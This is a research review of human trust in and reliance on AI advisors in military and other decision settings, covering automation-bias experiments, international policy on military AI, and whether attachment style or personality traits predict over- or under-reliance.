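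A different kind of training lets operators see the advisor fail. In an undergraduate thesis experiment, 113 people worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike. Some also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

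Among people whose AI had been reliable in the four earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of people without an AI. Everyone in a third group had earlier seen the AI make the same glaring error, rating a plainly low-risk situation as highly dangerous. Only 9.1 percent of them launched, about the same as without an AI.

The groups were small, and most participants had no relevant expertise. The test came minutes after the failure, so nobody knows how long the effect would last. The AI was wrong in the only test crisis, so the experiment also couldn't show whether these people would have ignored a correct warning. Jones and colleagues found with their chatbot that visible failures don't always make people cautious. Their students were unsure of the answer, whereas participants in the nuclear experiment had indicators to check the AI against. Showing failures may work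 mainly when operators have another source of evidence, so it would combine naturally with reliance drills.

Surveys of serving officers suggest that general enthusiasm for AI is not the main problem. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who were randomly assigned to read about different uses of AI. They trusted it least when it made strategic decisions without human oversight, about 19 percent less than in a baseline scenario. They supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Some officers may therefore use systems that they approve of in principle but do not fully trust.

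Lushenko recommends more testing, clearer doctrine and better education about what AI can and can't do, all of which a critic of compensation would welcome. But the survey measured officers' attitudes toward AI, not how much they relied on it. It also found differences among officers that a common policy wouldn't remove. Officers with more education trusted AI less, and those who feared losing an AI arms race trusted it more.

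### What governments have been asked to do

International proposals on automation bias mostly favour training and procedure. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Under a provision quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make informed judgments and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers commanders as well as analysts.

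The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons concern systems that can select and attack targets, so they apply to AI advisors only by analogy. The negotiators' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states test such weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and the responsible chain of command, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". States and individuals would remain responsible at all times under international law. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep other provisions that require these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

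Uniform advice makes predictability and traceability easier to achieve, but these provisions do not require it. A government could even present compensation as one of its measures against automation bias. The provisions on bias cover over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice, so a state could comply with them by training its officers to distrust all advice.

None of this is close to becoming a binding rule. In November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

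### What a lower average can hide

Supporters of compensation reply that all the evidence on training concerns averages. If West Point cadets follow wrong advice about 8 percent of the time, every cadet could be following roughly one wrong recommendation in 12, or one cadet in 12 could be following all of them and the rest none. In the first case, there is nobody to single out, and better training for everyone is the obvious next step. In the second, more training for everyone would waste the time of 11 cadets in 12, and the one who follows wrong advice might be the analyst on duty when the advisor is wrong.

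The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Each cadet saw, on average, about one wrong AI recommendation in the easier rounds, far too few to reveal a habit. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in those rounds, so at most 20 of the 236 cadets did so, but many of the others may not have seen any.

Critics of compensation can accept that such people exist and still want the advisor to treat everyone alike. Instructors could give these people extra practice, or the army could assign them to other work. But either approach requires identifying them first. Selecting operators by psychological testing, as the Pentagon planned to do after the *Vincennes*, requires traits that predict reliance just as much as adapting the advisor does.

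## Does attachment style predict trust in AI?

An army that wanted to test its officers for over-reliance on AI or scepticism about it might start with attachment style, since it describes how people depend on others. Several studies have compared attachment scores with trust in AI. The results on attachment avoidance are weak but fairly consistent, with avoidant people trusting AI slightly less than others do, or no differently. The results on attachment anxiety conflict, with anxious people trusting AI less than others did in some samples and more in one.

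### Why a theory about infants might apply to an advisor

In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person sees as stronger and wiser, such as a parent. This figure serves as a safe haven, giving comfort and support during distress, and as a secure base, giving the person confidence to explore. Psychologists later applied the theory to adult friendships and romances, and some have extended it to pets, groups and God. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) argues that people who can become attached to pets may treat AI similarly.

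An AI advisor has some properties of an attachment figure. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots are always available and respond without requiring intimacy. A military AI advisor would answer a nervous duty officer at three in the morning. Officers would also consult it under threat, which is when attachment theory expects differences in attachment to matter most.

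How far people treat AI this way is less clear. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) reports a pilot study of the roles AI played for 56 young Chinese adults. Three-quarters would count on AI for advice, but only 20 percent wanted it with them when they were upset, and 16 percent would want to tell it first about an achievement. The researchers classed 43 participants (77 percent) as using AI as a safe haven, but 42 of them would have qualified just by saying they would count on it for advice. Most of them may have seen AI as a useful source of information and felt no attachment to it.

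Yang and Oshio acknowledge that AI, unlike a parent or partner, can't decide to leave. Fear of abandonment is central to attachment anxiety, and an AI advisor gives people little cause for it. In their main study of 242 people, those who were anxious in human relationships were only slightly more likely to be anxious with AI (a correlation of .17). For avoidance, the correlation was zero.

The theory is also unclear about whether anxious attachment should raise or lower trust in an AI advisor. According to *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025), anxious people tend to think poorly of themselves and well of others. An anxious officer might therefore doubt their own judgment and defer to the advisor. But anxious people are also quick to notice signs that someone will let them down, which could make them distrust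 it.

Avoidant attachment could also either raise or lower trust in AI. Someone who dislikes depending on colleagues may dislike depending on a machine, or may find a machine easier because it requires no closeness. *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy* (Guglielmucci and Di Basilio, 2025) supports the second idea for therapy, but on thin evidence. In a survey of 735 Italian psychology students, people with either of two avoidant styles seemed less inclined towards human therapists, but the link was not significant for one of the styles.

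### Conflicting results on attachment anxiety

*Attachment and trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillath, Ai and colleagues, 2021) reported the earliest of the main results. In the first of its three studies, people with higher attachment anxiety trusted AI less. UCLA's summary of the research, *Are You Mistrustful Of AI?*, gives a sample of 178 women and 70 men with a median age of 21.5. The researchers told participants that AI included personal helpers such as Siri and Alexa, medical diagnostic aids and self-driving vehicles, so participants were judging a broad category of technology, much of which they may never have used.

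The other two studies tried to change how secure people felt. In the second, making people feel more anxious about attachment lowered their trust in AI, and making them feel more secure raised it. The third tested whether a good mood could explain the increase, because thinking about a loving relationship is also pleasant. Reminders of secure relationships raised trust compared with neutral material, but material that was only pleasant did not.

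These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but they concern a passing feeling. An officer's lasting attachment style may matter less than how secure the officer happens to feel that day. The reminders also contained no information about how reliable AI is, so the extra trust they produced was as likely to be misplaced as deserved. (Whether an advisor should be allowed to raise trust in this way is a question about manipulation.)

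Yang and Oshio found a similar pattern in China in May 2024. Among their 242 participants, people with higher attachment anxiety had less favourable attitudes to AI (r = −.25), as did people with higher avoidance (r = −.23). Each trait accounted for roughly 5 or 6 percent of the variation in attitudes. The attitude scale measured something broader than trust, since "I trust artificial intelligence" was only one of its five items.

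Wu and colleagues expected attachment anxiety to lower people's willingness to use an AI counsellor, largely because of the result from Gillath's team. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 239 US adults who had never used one. Participants read a short article about AI counselling, then answered 12 questions about whether they would trust it. Trust had almost no correlation with anxiety (−.02) and a small, non-significant one with avoidance (−.10).

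The same people also rated how likely they were to try AI counselling if they needed it. Here anxiety did seem to matter. Each additional unit of anxiety multiplied the odds of a stronger intention by 1.39, whereas the researchers had predicted a decrease. Wu and colleagues suggest that anxious people want reassurance and that an always-available counsellor can provide it.

This result is fragile. The simple correlation between anxiety and intention was only .06, and the effect appeared after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Their model also held avoidance constant. The two attachment scores correlated at .67 in this sample, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Adding both traits improved the model's fit by .007, compared with .28 for adding trust.

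Wang and colleagues found the opposite of the Kansas result. Between November 2024 and July 2025, they surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. They measured attachment with a 12-item questionnaire about romantic partners and trust with a single statement, "I trust ChatGPT to provide accurate information for my needs", which participants rated from 1 to 5.

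Users with a more anxious attachment style trusted ChatGPT more (β = 0.27), and those with a more avoidant style trusted it less (β = −0.15). Here β is the strength of each link after adjusting for the other trait, age, gender and how often they used ChatGPT. Together the two traits explained 10.8 percent of the variation in trust. More anxiously attached users also reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (β = 0.43), such as finding it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people.

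The main results compare as follows:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillath and colleagues | Mostly young adults | AI in general | Less trust | No significant link |
| Yang and Oshio | 242 Chinese adults, average age 24 | AI in general | Less favourable attitude (r = −.25) | Less favourable attitude (r = −.23) |
| Wu and colleagues | 239 US adults, average age 37 | An AI counsellor they had never used | No significant link (r = −.02) | No significant link (r = −.10) |
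| Wang and colleagues | 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18–25 | The accuracy of ChatGPT's information | More trust (β = 0.27) | Less trust (β = −0.15) |

### Possible explanations

Chance probably doesn't fully explain the different results. With 239 people, a measured correlation of −.02 is compatible with a true value between about −.15 and .11. This range excludes both the −.25 from China and the result for ChatGPT users, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .33. The samples or the questions probably differ in a way that affects the correlation.

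Changes in AI might explain the different results. The Kansas studies predate ChatGPT, and anxious people may have warmed to AI once they had something helpful to talk to. But the negative result from China dates from May 2024, when ChatGPT was already widely available, and only six months before Wang and colleagues began collecting data.

The Chinese sample also counts against explanations based on youth or experience. Its members were about as young as the ChatGPT users and used ChatGPT or something similar about three times a week on average, but the more anxious among them still tended to view AI less favourably. Culture or heavier use among the ChatGPT sample could explain the difference, so this isn't a clean test.

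Studying only frequent users can mislead in another way. If anxiety puts most people off AI, the anxious people who still use it heavily would be those with unusual faith in it. A survey of heavy users would then find that anxious people trust AI more, even if they trust it less in the population as a whole. This can happen only if anxiety affects how much people use AI, and the available evidence suggests that it doesn't. Anxiety had no significant link with how often people in the Chinese sample used AI, or with how many messages the ChatGPT users sent. But both samples consisted of people who already used AI, so they would miss anyone whom anxiety had put off entirely.

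Measuring trust with one question is a weakness, but it probably didn't reverse the result. A single question has more random error than a 12-item scale, and random error usually makes a correlation look weaker. The question's topic may matter more, because someone can believe that ChatGPT gives accurate answers about homework and still be uneasy about AI as a whole.

This suggests that anxious people distrust AI in the abstract but trust a familiar chatbot, which is the explanation that best fits the results. Anxious people are alert to threats, and AI in the abstract may bring to mind car crashes and lost jobs. A familiar chatbot is a patient helper that never turns them away. Anxiety made no difference to trust in an AI counsellor that people had only read about, which falls somewhere between the two. But it is easy to find an explanation that fits four results after the fact. A proper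 test would ask the same people how much they trust AI in general and how much they trust a system they use every day.

Wu and colleagues offer two other explanations for their result. People may want more empathy from a counsellor than from a self-driving car, so attachment may affect trust in the two differently. And a calm online survey may not have made anyone feel threatened, in which case anxious people would have had little reason to behave differently. The second explanation matters for military use, because officers in combat are under threat. It could explain why one study found no link, but it can't explain why ChatGPT users showed a positive link, since they were also answering an online survey.

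Anxiety scores may also partly reflect how people are feeling at the time. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* (Hadar Shoval, Refoua and colleagues, 2026) studied 584 adults who used generative AI. Overall, 29 percent had used it for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47 percent of those in severe distress. Anxiously attached people were more likely to do so, but their current distress explained most of the difference. If the same is true of trust, an advisor would do better to consider an officer's current state than a questionnaire from years ago.

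*Mentalizing Without a Mind* (Yirmiya and Fonagy, 2025) describes the findings on attachment and trust in AI as mixed.

### What this means for an advisor

A designer relying on the Kansas findings would expect an officer with high attachment anxiety to trust the advisor too little, and would have it give reasons to accept its recommendations. If the designer relied on the ChatGPT findings instead, the concern would be too much trust, and the advisor would be built to slow the officer down. Until researchers know which finding applies to a planning tool, using the anxiety score could easily make the officer's decisions worse. If familiarity explains the conflict between the findings, the right adjustment might reverse as the officer gets used to the system.

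Avoidance is a more promising basis for adaptation, because avoidant people did not trust AI significantly more in any of the four studies. But the links are small, and acting on them would mean trying to increase sceptics' trust, which is the riskier kind of compensation. Wang and colleagues advise against trying to do this with avoidant users, and would instead give them step-by-step reasoning and sources they can check. For anxious users, they recommend a chatbot that answers honestly even when the user wants agreement. An advisor could reasonably offer both features to everyone, without an attachment test.

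Even the strongest of these results would be a poor guide to how much a particular person trusts AI. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a prediction based on traits that explain 10.8 percent of the variation in trust would correctly place a person above or below the group's median about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

### Traces of attachment in chat logs

Wang and colleagues also analysed participants' messages to ChatGPT. They had usable chat histories from 105 people and kept only messages shorter than 20 words, to exclude pasted homework and code. This left 19,930 messages. A program called LIWC counted words in categories such as emotion, social life and the future, and the researchers compared each person's averages with their attachment scores.

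Anxious people used more emotional words (r = .31), more words such as "I" and "me" (r = .28) and more language about the future (r = .28). These correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing about 80 measures. After the correction, no measure correlated significantly with avoidance, so this method did not identify the people who trusted ChatGPT least.

The correlations rest on 105 people, each contributing one average, so the number of messages makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At that sample size, a measured correlation of .31 is compatible with a true correlation from about .13 to .47. The results describe differences between groups, and inferring one officer's attachment style from their messages would be much harder.

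It is also unclear whether the traces would appear in military work. The researchers read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones. Requests for technical or homework help made up 59 percent of the anxious group's messages and 77 percent of the avoidant group's. Self-expression made up 13 percent and 7 percent, respectively. One such message read, "Can you please love me?" If messages like these produced much of the correlation with emotional words, logs of convoy planning might contain few such traces.

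### From trust to following wrong advice

All four studies measured self-reported trust or attitudes. None gave people recommendations of known quality and recorded which ones they followed, so none can show that attachment style leads to over-reliance or under-reliance. If ChatGPT is usually accurate on the questions students ask, the anxious users, who trusted it more, may have been better calibrated than the avoidant ones.

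Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring reliance. They found that anxiously attached users reported more change in their behaviour (β = 0.19), and concluded that these users are more likely to heed ChatGPT's advice. But only one of the measure's three statements mentions ChatGPT's suggestions, and it is about writing style. The other two are about whether ChatGPT has changed how people learn and how they communicate professionally. Someone who had adopted only good suggestions could agree with all three.

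Anxiety did not significantly predict worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT. However, the estimate was positive (β = 0.18) and almost the same as the one for behaviour change, but less precise. Anxious users may well worry more, which a larger study could test. The result therefore does not show that they trust ChatGPT more without noticing any danger.

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study that links attachment anxiety to problematic use of conversational AI, especially among people who form an emotional bond with it and see it as human-like. This doesn't show whether attachment style predicts trust either, because a person can use a chatbot compulsively and still reject its bad advice, or use it once a week and accept everything it says.

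At least one project, *Who Listens to AI?* (published in Chinese as *谁更听信AI?*), has examined advice-taking itself, with two experiments on whether attachment style affects how people take advice from AI and from humans. The first had 196 participants, split by attachment style and by whether their advice came from a person or an AI. This design is much better for studying advice-taking than a trust survey, but it can reveal over-reliance only if the researchers count responses to wrong advice separately.

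Attachment could also affect reliance without changing trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted human experts more than AI but often avoided asking them, out of social anxiety and fear of being judged. An officer who fears looking foolish in front of a superior might likewise consult the advisor constantly while doubting its answers, and so would score as a sceptic on a trust questionnaire.

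If attachment affects reliance only through trust, its effect is probably tiny. Attachment and trust correlate at about .33 among ChatGPT users, and Patton's average correlation between trust in automation and use of it is .15. Multiplying them gives about .05, which would mean that attachment explains about a quarter of 1 percent of the differences in use. With the higher correlation of .425 between trust and following AI advice, it would still explain only about 2 percent. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which even a general tendency to trust, which would seem a more direct predictor than attachment, did not predict reliance on AI.

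None of the four samples consisted of officers or other professionals who make decisions with AI advice. Officers are selected and trained, so their attachment scores may vary less than the public's, which would make any link with trust harder to detect. They would also be judging a tool their organization told them to use, whereas people choose ChatGPT for themselves.

By late 2026, the journal's page for Wu and colleagues' study listed 22 later works that cite it. Judging by their titles, most concern mental health, companionship or emotional support, including a three-wave study of attachment style and romantic AI companions. No title mentions the armed forces or suggests a repeat of the Kansas experiments with reminders of secure relationships.

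## Do personality and thinking style predict reliance on AI advice?

Besides attachment style, researchers have studied whether the Big Five, need for cognition (how much people enjoy thinking) and decision-making habits are linked to how people respond to AI advice. Some have recorded what people do with the advice as well as how much they say they trust it. Agreeable people seem more likely to follow AI advice, and people with a high need for cognition may be less likely to follow it when it is wrong. But the effects are small, and several appear in one sample but not in another.

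### Personality and reported trust

Most early research asked people to rate their trust, often in robots or self-driving cars. Agreeable, open and extraverted people tended to report more trust in AI, and neurotic people less. Conscientious people reported more trust in some studies and less in others. Many expected links did not appear.

How people feel at the time may matter as much as these lasting traits. In *Scared to Trust?*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people about their personality and how anxious they felt just then. The participants drove with an automated driving system in a simulator for about five minutes, then rated their trust in it. Those who had felt more anxious trusted it less (r = −.40). People with higher self-esteem trusted it more (r = .37), apparently because they had felt less anxious.

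With so few people, the true correlation between anxiety and trust could be anywhere from about −.13 to −.62. The researchers also measured trust, not reliance, and told participants when to switch the system on.

### A card game with random advice

Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, measured both trust and behaviour. They had 171 volunteers play ten rounds of a card game, guessing whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. A third of the players had no help. The others saw random suggestions presented as coming from earlier players or from an AI.

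None of the Big Five predicted how often people followed the suggestions. Locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them, came closer. People with a stronger sense of control followed the suggestions slightly less often, which accounted for about 3 percent of the differences between players. But if there were no real link, a result at least this strong would still occur about 8 percent of the time (p = .083), which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. In the driving simulator, people with a stronger sense of control had, if anything, trusted the automation more.

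The game was a poor test of whether personality predicts reliance, though, because few players seem to have relied on the suggestions much, which left little variation to predict. A player who ignored the suggestions would have agreed with about five of the ten by chance. The players who received suggestions agreed with 4.8 on average, and their scores varied no more than chance would produce.

### Who uses good advice

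*The Type to Listen to the Machine?* (Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and Fügener, 2023) found clearer links with a more realistic task. The researchers asked 595 people to forecast demand for ten products, showed them an AI's forecasts and let them revise their own. Agreeable people and neurotic people used the AI's advice more. Open people used it less, which the researchers had not expected. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no apparent difference.

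Two of these results are the opposite of what research on trust would suggest, since neurotic people tend to report less trust in AI and open people more. An advisor that used the trust findings would have wrongly predicted who would reject its forecasts.

According to Asbach's doctoral thesis, *Do I want to work with this AI?* (2024), which includes the experiment, the AI's forecasts were the best possible with the information available. Participants would have done best by adopting them completely, so using the advice more meant less under-reliance. The experiment therefore could not show whether agreeable people also follow bad advice. Asbach suggests that the link with agreeableness might fade if people saw the AI make mistakes.

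The links may also be weak, even though they are statistically significant. In a sample of 595, a correlation as small as .08 is significant, but it would account for less than 1 percent of the differences between people.

### Passing the decision to someone else

A habit of avoiding decisions might predict reliance better than a broad trait such as agreeableness. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways people cope with the stress of deciding: searching carefully for information (vigilance), deciding in an anxious rush (hypervigilance) and leaving decisions to others (buckpassing). One item for buckpassing reads "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

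The researchers analysed the answers of 810 volunteers from 69 countries, each of whom judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could answer alone or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, and could then ask for an explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for six statements and wrong for four.

People who scored high in buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict for 33 percent of statements, compared with 25 percent for those who scored low. They were also more likely to say they had relied on it most or all of the time (20 percent, compared with 12 percent of low scorers). People with higher buckpassing scores spent less time on the explanations, while more vigilant people spent more. Vigilance and hypervigilance did not predict whether people looked at the verdict.

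This evidence is more about consulting an AI than about following it. People were right only 23 percent of the time when they had looked at a wrong verdict, compared with 57 percent when they had not. But people may have looked mainly when they were unsure, so the AI did not necessarily cause the whole gap. High buckpassers did somewhat worse than low buckpassers after seeing wrong verdicts, but the difference was not significant. Mei and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether buckpassers over-rely on AI or just consult it more often.

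The link with consulting the AI is also weak. It fell just short of significance (p = .06) after the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. The three decision-making styles together explained 0.6 percent of the variation in whether people looked at the verdict, and adding the other characteristics raised this to 3.3 percent. The analysis accounted for 47 percent when it also allowed for any consistent differences between participants and between statements. Some of this must reflect which statements people found hard. The rest would be a real tendency to consult the AI or not, which the questionnaire barely captured.

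### The same puzzles, different traits

The alien-patient experiments by Swaroop and colleagues come closer to measuring over-reliance, because the researchers knew when the AI's answer was wrong. In both experiments, participants first filled in personality questionnaires, and the researchers later compared over-reliers with everyone else.

In the experiment with 147 people, the over-reliers, defined as the half of the sample who most often gave the AI's answer when a better one existed, scored lower in openness and need for cognition. (People low in need for cognition tend to agree with statements such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much," an item Jones and colleagues used in their chatbot experiments.) In the experiment with 526 people, the researchers identified over-reliers from two probe questions, and neither difference was significant. Over-reliers in that experiment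 were more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions that differ from one's own, which the smaller experiment had not measured.

Over-reliers were probably less neurotic. The paper's text reports this, with a negative coefficient (−0.25), although the heading above it can be read to mean the opposite. There were also hints of this in the team's earlier experiment, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023).

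The results compare as follows with those from the forecasting task:

| Trait | People high in the trait (Asbach and colleagues, 595 people) | Over-reliers (Swaroop and colleagues, 147 people) | Over-reliers (Swaroop and colleagues, 526 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Used good advice more | No significant difference | Higher (p = .022) |
| Neuroticism | Used good advice more | No significant difference | Lower (p < .001) |
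| Openness | Used good advice less | Lower (p = .020) | No significant difference |
| Extraversion | No apparent link | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Conscientiousness | No apparent link | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Need for cognition | Not tested | Lower (p = .038) | No significant difference (p = .13) |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Not tested | Not measured | Lower (p < .001) |

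Agreeableness has the simplest interpretation. Agreeable people used good advice more and, in the larger puzzle experiment, were also more likely to follow bad advice, so they may tend to go along with whatever the AI recommends. But they don't necessarily use AI more often. Mei and colleagues cite a study of students in India and Thailand in which the more agreeable ones used ChatGPT less.

The two results on neuroticism could both be true, although they look contradictory, because the advice was good in one experiment and bad in the other. People who worry may rely on a forecast they can't check, but check the answer to a puzzle. If so, neurotic people relied on AI well in both experiments. They tend to report less trust, but an advisor that treated them as sceptics for that reason would be trying to fix a problem they didn't have. This is only a guess, since nobody in these experiments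 did both tasks.

### Why the findings keep changing

Part of the inconsistency comes from treating p = .05 as the border between a link and no link. The p-values for need for cognition imply a correlation with over-reliance of about −.17 in the sample of 147 and −.07 in the sample of 526. These correlations do not differ significantly, and a true correlation of about −.09 would fit both. The team's earlier experiment also found weak evidence of a link in the same direction. Need for cognition may therefore have a small effect that these experiments had too few participants to detect reliably.

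If the true correlation is −.09, the chance of a significant result is about one in five in an experiment with 147 people and about one in two in an experiment with 526. About half the time, one of these experiments would produce a significant result and the other would not, even if people behaved the same way in both. Any significant correlation in the smaller experiment would also overstate the strength of the link, because a correlation has to be at least .16 in size to be significant with 147 people.

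Testing many traits creates the opposite problem of false alarms. The smaller puzzle experiment tested six traits. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 26 percent. A standard precaution is to divide the .05 threshold by the number of tests. Openness and need for cognition would both fail this stricter test in the sample of 147, and agreeableness would fail it in the sample of 526. Neuroticism and actively open-minded thinking would pass.

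Short questionnaires also make any relationship harder to detect. Swaroop and colleagues measured the Big Five with ten questions, two per trait, and need for cognition with four. If half the variation in scores on such a short scale were noise, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .14. Reliance is also hard to measure from a few decisions, and two probe questions give only a rough estimate of someone's usual reliance.

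The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice puzzles, who made up a quarter of those recruited for the smaller experiment and 17 percent for the larger one. This was reasonable, since someone who doesn't understand a puzzle can't judge advice about it. But if people who dislike effortful thinking were more likely to fail, the exclusions removed some of the people whose reliance the questionnaire should have predicted. An army that selects its officers by ability would have the same difficulty using the questionnaire to predict their reliance.

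Traits may also matter only in some tasks. Someone who enjoys thinking can catch an AI's mistake in a logic puzzle, but enjoying thinking is little help in predicting a random card. Even within one task, traits could affect the decision to consult an AI differently from the later decision to follow its advice. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, need for cognition did not significantly predict whether people used AI for a task (β = −0.07), but a favourable attitude to AI did (β = 0.26).

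*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) suggests that people judge each piece of AI advice as it comes, so the decision to follow it may depend more on the situation than on personal traits. People who thought more highly of AI's abilities asked for its advice more often but did not rely on it significantly more once they had it. Age, gender, education and employment didn't predict reliance either. People who used AI frequently relied on its advice more, but the correlation was only .16.

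Swaroop and colleagues similarly suspect that over-reliance depends on the task, the form of the advice and how willing a person is to make an effort that day, rather than being a stable trait. This would fit Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, in which doctors accepted far more misdiagnoses at moments when their trust was high. It would also limit how well any personality test could predict over-reliance, even with a longer questionnaire or a larger sample.

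### What a personality score would add

Actively open-minded thinking looks the most promising of the measures in these experiments. It had the largest coefficient in the sample of 526 (−0.51), and it plausibly matters because someone who considers other possibilities is more likely to notice a better answer than the AI's. But the result comes from a single experiment with one kind of puzzle, so it needs repeating.

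Another option is to ask people directly how carefully they use AI. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a questionnaire that does this and compares the answers with the Big Five personality traits. People who said they used AI critically tended to be more open and more extraverted (r = .21 for each). Conscientiousness was almost unrelated to reported critical use (r = .04), though it might seem the obvious trait for someone who checks things. These are self-reports, however, and the students in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues followed advice much more readily than they said they would.

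The known links are too weak to be much use for an individual operator. If need for cognition has the correlation of −.09 suggested above, an advisor that used it to guess whether someone belonged to the more reliant half of a group would be right about 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Using several traits together might help a little, but their predictions can conflict. For an officer who is both very agreeable and very open, the forecasting results would predict more use of the advice than average based on one trait and less based on the other.

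A personality score also adds little once an advisor has data on how someone behaves. In the experiment with 147 people, Swaroop and colleagues tried to identify over-reliers from answers to two probe questions. Adding need for cognition and openness, the two traits that had differed significantly in that sample, did not improve the predictions.

Asbach also reports an experiment that directly tested tailoring advice to personality, with 605 people on the same kind of forecasting task. Adding a persuasive message to the AI's advice raised use of the advice from about 51 to 69 percent. The message was matched to some people's regulatory focus (whether they care more about achieving gains or avoiding losses) and mismatched to others'. Matched messages worked no better than mismatched ones, which suggests that giving everyone the same message would have worked as well. The experiment tested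 only one trait and one kind of message.

None of these behavioural experiments focused on officers, pilots or doctors. In the nearest military evidence, the small study of US Army aviators by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, even a general propensity to trust automation did not predict how much the aviators used it. Experienced professionals also know much more about their work than volunteers know about alien medicine. In the food experiment, people who rated their knowledge of nutrition above average consulted the AI less than those who rated it average, and this difference was clearer than the one for buckpassing. An officer's skill at the task may therefore predict reliance better than personality does.

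## Can an advisor tell who is prone to over-rely or under-rely?

A correlation describes a group, but an advisor has to decide how to treat one officer. It could use a personality questionnaire, the officer's writing, a log of past decisions, physical signals such as gaze and heart rate, or the officer's own reports of trust. The best results so far have come from deliberately giving the officer wrong advice and seeing what they do.

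### From a correlation to one officer

Suppose an advisor knows an officer's score on some trait and has to guess whether the officer relies on advice more or less than the median colleague. If trait and reliance are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud) with correlation r, the best guess is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is about 60 percent for r = 0.3 and 63 percent for r = 0.4, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

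The formula comes from geometry. On a standard scale, reliance equals r × trait + √(1 − r²) × noise, where noise is everything other than the trait that affects reliance. If we plot the trait on one axis and the noise on the other, officers are spread evenly in all directions around the centre. The direction of increasing reliance makes an angle of arccos(r) with the trait axis, so the guess is wrong for arccos(r)/180° of officers. For r = 0.3, the angle is 72.5°, which gives an error rate of 72.5/180, or 40 percent.

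An army may care more about finding the extreme cases. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical army of 1,000 officers that singles out the 100 with the highest trait scores.

| Correlation between trait and reliance | Officers placed in the correct half | Of the 100 singled out, how many are among the 100 most reliant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 13 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22 |
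| 0.4 | 63% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 32 |

With r = 0.3, 78 of the 100 officers singled out would get a correction meant for somebody else. The advisor can be only slightly more confident about an officer with an unusual score. An officer who scores higher than 95 percent of colleagues has a 70 percent chance of being more reliant than the median, compared with 53 percent for one who scores higher than 60 percent of colleagues.

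A trait would need a correlation of .95 with reliance to place 90 percent of officers in the correct half. Few questionnaires produce scores that correlate that strongly even when the same people take them twice.

### Personality from text

An advisor might avoid the questionnaire by having a language model infer personality from what the officer writes. This seems to work better with some texts than others. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score the Big Five from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched people's own questionnaire answers about as well as established benchmarks did, or better. These benchmarks included ratings by someone who knows the person.

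Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results from interviews in which 518 US adults talked about recent experiences. No correlation with the questionnaire exceeded .27. Yet a model run repeatedly on the same interviews gave nearly the same scores each time, so anyone who checked such a system by running it twice could mistake consistency for accuracy. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tried a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and other methods, but the correlations they reported were all below .26.

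A model assesses personality better when it can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a guided conversation produced scores that correlated with those from a standard questionnaire at .38 to .58. But having an air defence advisor interview officers about their feelings would have little advantage over giving them the questionnaire.

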